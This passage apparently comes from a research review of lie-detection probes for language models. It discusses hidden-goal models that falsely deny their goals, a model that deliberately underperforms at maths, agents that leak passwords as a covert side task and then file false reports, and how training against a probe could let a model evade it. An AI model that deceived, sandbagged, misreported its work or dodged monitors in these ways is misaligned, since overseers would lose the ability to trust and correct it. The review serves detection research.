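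| Probabilities of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe ranked lies above honest replies 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Much of its failure therefore came from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary chats.

A language model that judged the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This figure overstates how well the judge detects lies in general, because the researchers had already discarded lies that the reasoning didn't reveal. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a more general circularity, which is that researchers can show a model believes the opposite of what it says only if they have some way to detect the belief. A lie that no available method can detect therefore never enters the test set.

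Hollinsworth and colleagues later obtained much better results on seven of these hidden-goal models and an eighth that they trained themselves. Their probe was a small transformer that used activations from several layers and many tokens. Its AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 on five models and was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models. A simpler method, which compares the probabilities that the model gives to admitting and denying that it lied, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

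On the model that underperforms at maths, the probe scored only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model doesn't necessarily believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks. In support, they report that the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The explanation may be right, but they had kept only false denials that a monitor of the model's reasoning flagged as lies. If a low probe score can outweigh those flags, researchers can always attribute a failure of the probe to a missing belief.

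### Comparing trained models with each other

In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, where the denial is true for one and false for the other. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and the probe's scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.995. A network with random weights can't separate the transcripts if their wording is the same.

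A comparison between two models has its own weakness, because the probe may detect which model it is reading. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested detectors that classify text after another network has turned it into vectors. When the honest and deceptive examples came from different models, the detectors caught 89% of cases of deliberate underperformance, but they caught only 2% when both kinds of example came from the same model. Activations could reveal a model's identity even more easily than its text does, since fine-tuning can shift all of them.

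Crossing two models with two goals removes this problem. Suppose model A has goal a, model B has goal b, and each denies both. If s(A, a) is the average score of a fixed probe when A denies a, the researcher can calculate

D = [s(A, a) − s(A, b)] − [s(B, a) − s(B, b)].

If the probe's score depends only on which model is answering, both brackets are zero. If it depends only on the wording of the questions, the brackets are equal and cancel. D is large only if the score depends on whether a model is denying its own goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model about goals it had and goals it lacked, but they trained a separate probe for each model, so the scores aren't directly comparable across models.

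Comparing two contexts within a single model avoids the identity problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their eighth model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behave normally with users on a free plan. The system prompt states which kind of user is present. When the model denied having this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the denials, with 2% false alarms. It flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that doesn't "believe" it has the goal.

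These comparisons are evidence about what a model believes about itself, but not about whether it aims to mislead. Testing for intent requires two cases that share the belief and the false statement and differ only in the aim. For example, a prompt could explain that Ann is writing a quiz and wants a wrong answer, while Ben will book a flight based on the reply. One of them then asks which country Chicago is in, and the model answers "Canada" whoever asks. If Ann and Ben swap roles in half of the prompts, neither name predicts whether the answer would mislead the person who asked. A classifier that counts words would then score 0.5, and a random network probably not much more.

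Even a perfect score on this test could mean only that the model represents whether the person will rely on the answer. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, cites a definition that suggests a further check. On that definition, a system deceives if it causes false beliefs and does so because those beliefs serve its goals. (Deception in this sense needn't involve a false statement, and Berger's truth probes generally caught misleading truths less often than lies.)

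The word "because" makes the definition testable. A researcher could add to the prompt that Ben has already looked at a map, so the answer "Canada" can no longer fool him. A model that gave the false answer in order to mislead him should then stop giving it, while a model that answers falsely out of habit would continue. The right pair for testing a probe for intent would be two models that know the same facts and give the same false answer, but respond differently to this change.

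### Changing the activations

A model may also hold a belief without using it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a similar network trained on mixed tenses. Both networks started from pretrained word vectors. With random vectors instead, accuracy was about 61%, so much of the information about tense came from the pretrained vectors. The probe did well above chance because of learned information that the network did not need for its task.

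Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe detects by changing the activations and watching the model's behaviour. In steering, they replace an activation h with h + αv while the model generates text, where v is a direction such as the probe's and α sets the strength. If the model's lies depend on that direction, pushing against it should make the model more honest.

Directions that detect lies well often fail this test. In *Rift* (2026), a direction that separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93 did not restore the truth in any of eight attempts on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Eight attempts are few, since a method that works a third of the time would fail all eight about 4% of the time, but larger experiments had similar results. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the direction that recovered the secret perfectly made at most 2 of the rewarded Gemma model's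 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In *The Geometry of Lies*, steering one way along a deception probe's direction changed how often a model disclosed a hidden fact by 0.02, and steering the other way changed it by −0.09. Both confidence intervals included zero.

*The Agent Knew* (2026) studied agents that break a rule and then report on their work. Steering along the directions that best detected false reports either failed to reduce them or made the reports unusable. Steering along a separate "honesty" direction, which was worse at detection, cut the share of false reports from 0.67 to 0.45, and from 0.77 to 0.52 in a replication. Steering only the agent's reasoning worked about as well as steering both the reasoning and the report.

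Some directions taken from deceptive text do affect lying, but the effect depends on the strength of the steering. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) steered a model on prompts where it sometimes made things up without being told to. A judge gave the unsteered replies an average deception score of 6.2. Weak steering against any of four deception directions lowered the score to between 1.0 and 2.3, while six random directions left it between 4.5 and 7.0. At three times that strength, one of the four deception directions raised the score to 35.8 and made the replies less coherent.

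A failed intervention is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a belief, since the model may hold several copies of the information or use it at another layer. A successful intervention needs controls. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that adding the same push on every trial may just favour one answer. If steering makes a model output "1" more often, some lies will become true by accident. *The Geometry of Lies* reports a more specific effect from a small run. Subtracting a "knowledge" direction raised the share of questions on which the model denied knowing an answer from 0.05 to 0.70, although it could still give those answers when tested. Random directions raised the share by at most 0.10, and results on general-knowledge items didn't change.

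That result shows that the direction affects what the model says about its own knowledge, but it doesn't show an intent to deceive. Steering would provide evidence of intent only if it changed the model's answer to Ben, who relies on that answer, and left the wrong answer for Ann's quiz unchanged.

### When prediction is enough

Many uses of a probe don't require evidence about belief or intent. On the opposing view, a monitor only has to predict harmful behaviour, whatever feature it relies on. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) takes this position about its own results. Its labels record what an agent did, so it presents the signals it found as predictors of behaviour, not as direct evidence of deceptive intent.

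Hollinsworth and colleagues tested such a monitor. In one set of tests, AI agents sometimes worked on a hidden side task, such as leaking passwords. At a 1% false alarm rate, one of their probes on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 73% of the steps that served the side task. Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 35% of the same steps from the text of the agent's actions, and the Qwen model caught 42% when it monitored itself. The probe may detect that the agent is doing something the user didn't ask for, which isn't the same as lying, but it would still be useful to a company that wants to stop password leaks.

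Prediction is enough when a flag leads to a quick check. If one step in 1,000 serves a hidden task, only about 7% of alarms from a monitor with these error rates will be correct. That is acceptable if someone reviews each flagged step, but far too low to treat an alarm as proof that the model lied.

Future cases also need to resemble the ones used to build the monitor. A team at Anthropic elicited lies from open models in 12 settings and trained the same models to classify whether they had lied. The AUROC reached 0.95 on types of lie included in training, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on types left out. Detection rates can also depend heavily on how the threshold is set. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce Apollo Research's detection rate of 96% on role-playing lies only by copying an apparent error in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the rate fell to 73.2%.

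The predictive view works least well when researchers want to rely on a probe not raising an alarm. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a safety argument that there is at least a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. A probe that detects only a correlate of lying can't support that claim, because a model might lie without showing the correlate. The risk is greater if developers train the model to avoid setting off the probe, since the model could then lose the correlate and keep the goal.
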